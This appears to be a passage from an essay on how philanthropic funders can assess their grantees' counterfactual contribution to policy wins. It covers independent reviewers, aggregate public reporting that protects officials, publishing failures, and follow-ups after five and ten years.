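When a funder relies on a few large wins, it becomes more important to estimate correctly how much its grantees contributed to them. Suppose a funder makes twenty grants of $1 million each, and only one is followed by the policy it sought, which is worth $60 million. If the grantee's counterfactual impact was 80%, the portfolio produced $48 million of value for $20 million. If it was 20%, the portfolio produced only $12 million, less than the grants cost. Someone other than the programme officer who backed the winning grant should choose between those estimates.

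An outside reviewer could see the names and documents without publishing them. The funder could let the reviewer pick grants at random and find officials without asking grantees for suggestions. The public report might then include only a total, such as that four of the thirty policy grants that ended five years ago probably changed a government decision. That figure would be very unlikely to expose an official, and donors would learn more from it than from a list of activities. A small funder could pool its grants with other funders' grants to make individual cases harder to identify.

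Publishing failures also helps other groups avoid them. Officials told ORS that grantees sometimes misunderstood when they could still influence Congress, which is a useful lesson for anyone who lobbies there. N Square's *After Eight* reports on a nuclear innovation programme that MacArthur and four other funders launched, and includes a section on where the programme "tripped up". A funder can describe a mistake in useful detail without naming the official or the grantee.

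Hilton's proposal to revisit policy wins after five and ten years would suit funders too. MacArthur could now ask whether the Navy is any closer to changing its fuel, whether Japan has less plutonium, and whether Finland uses the record-keeping system. MacArthur's capstone evaluation covered only the later grants, so it didn't settle these questions. By the time of a follow-up, some grantees will no longer depend on the funder and some officials will have left government, so both may speak more freely. The funder should still save documents and record interviews soon after each decision.

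Cost is a weak reason for the largest funders not to check what their earlier grants achieved. If Coefficient Giving set aside 0.5% of the $1 billion it expected to commit to AI safety in 2026, it would have $5 million for this work.
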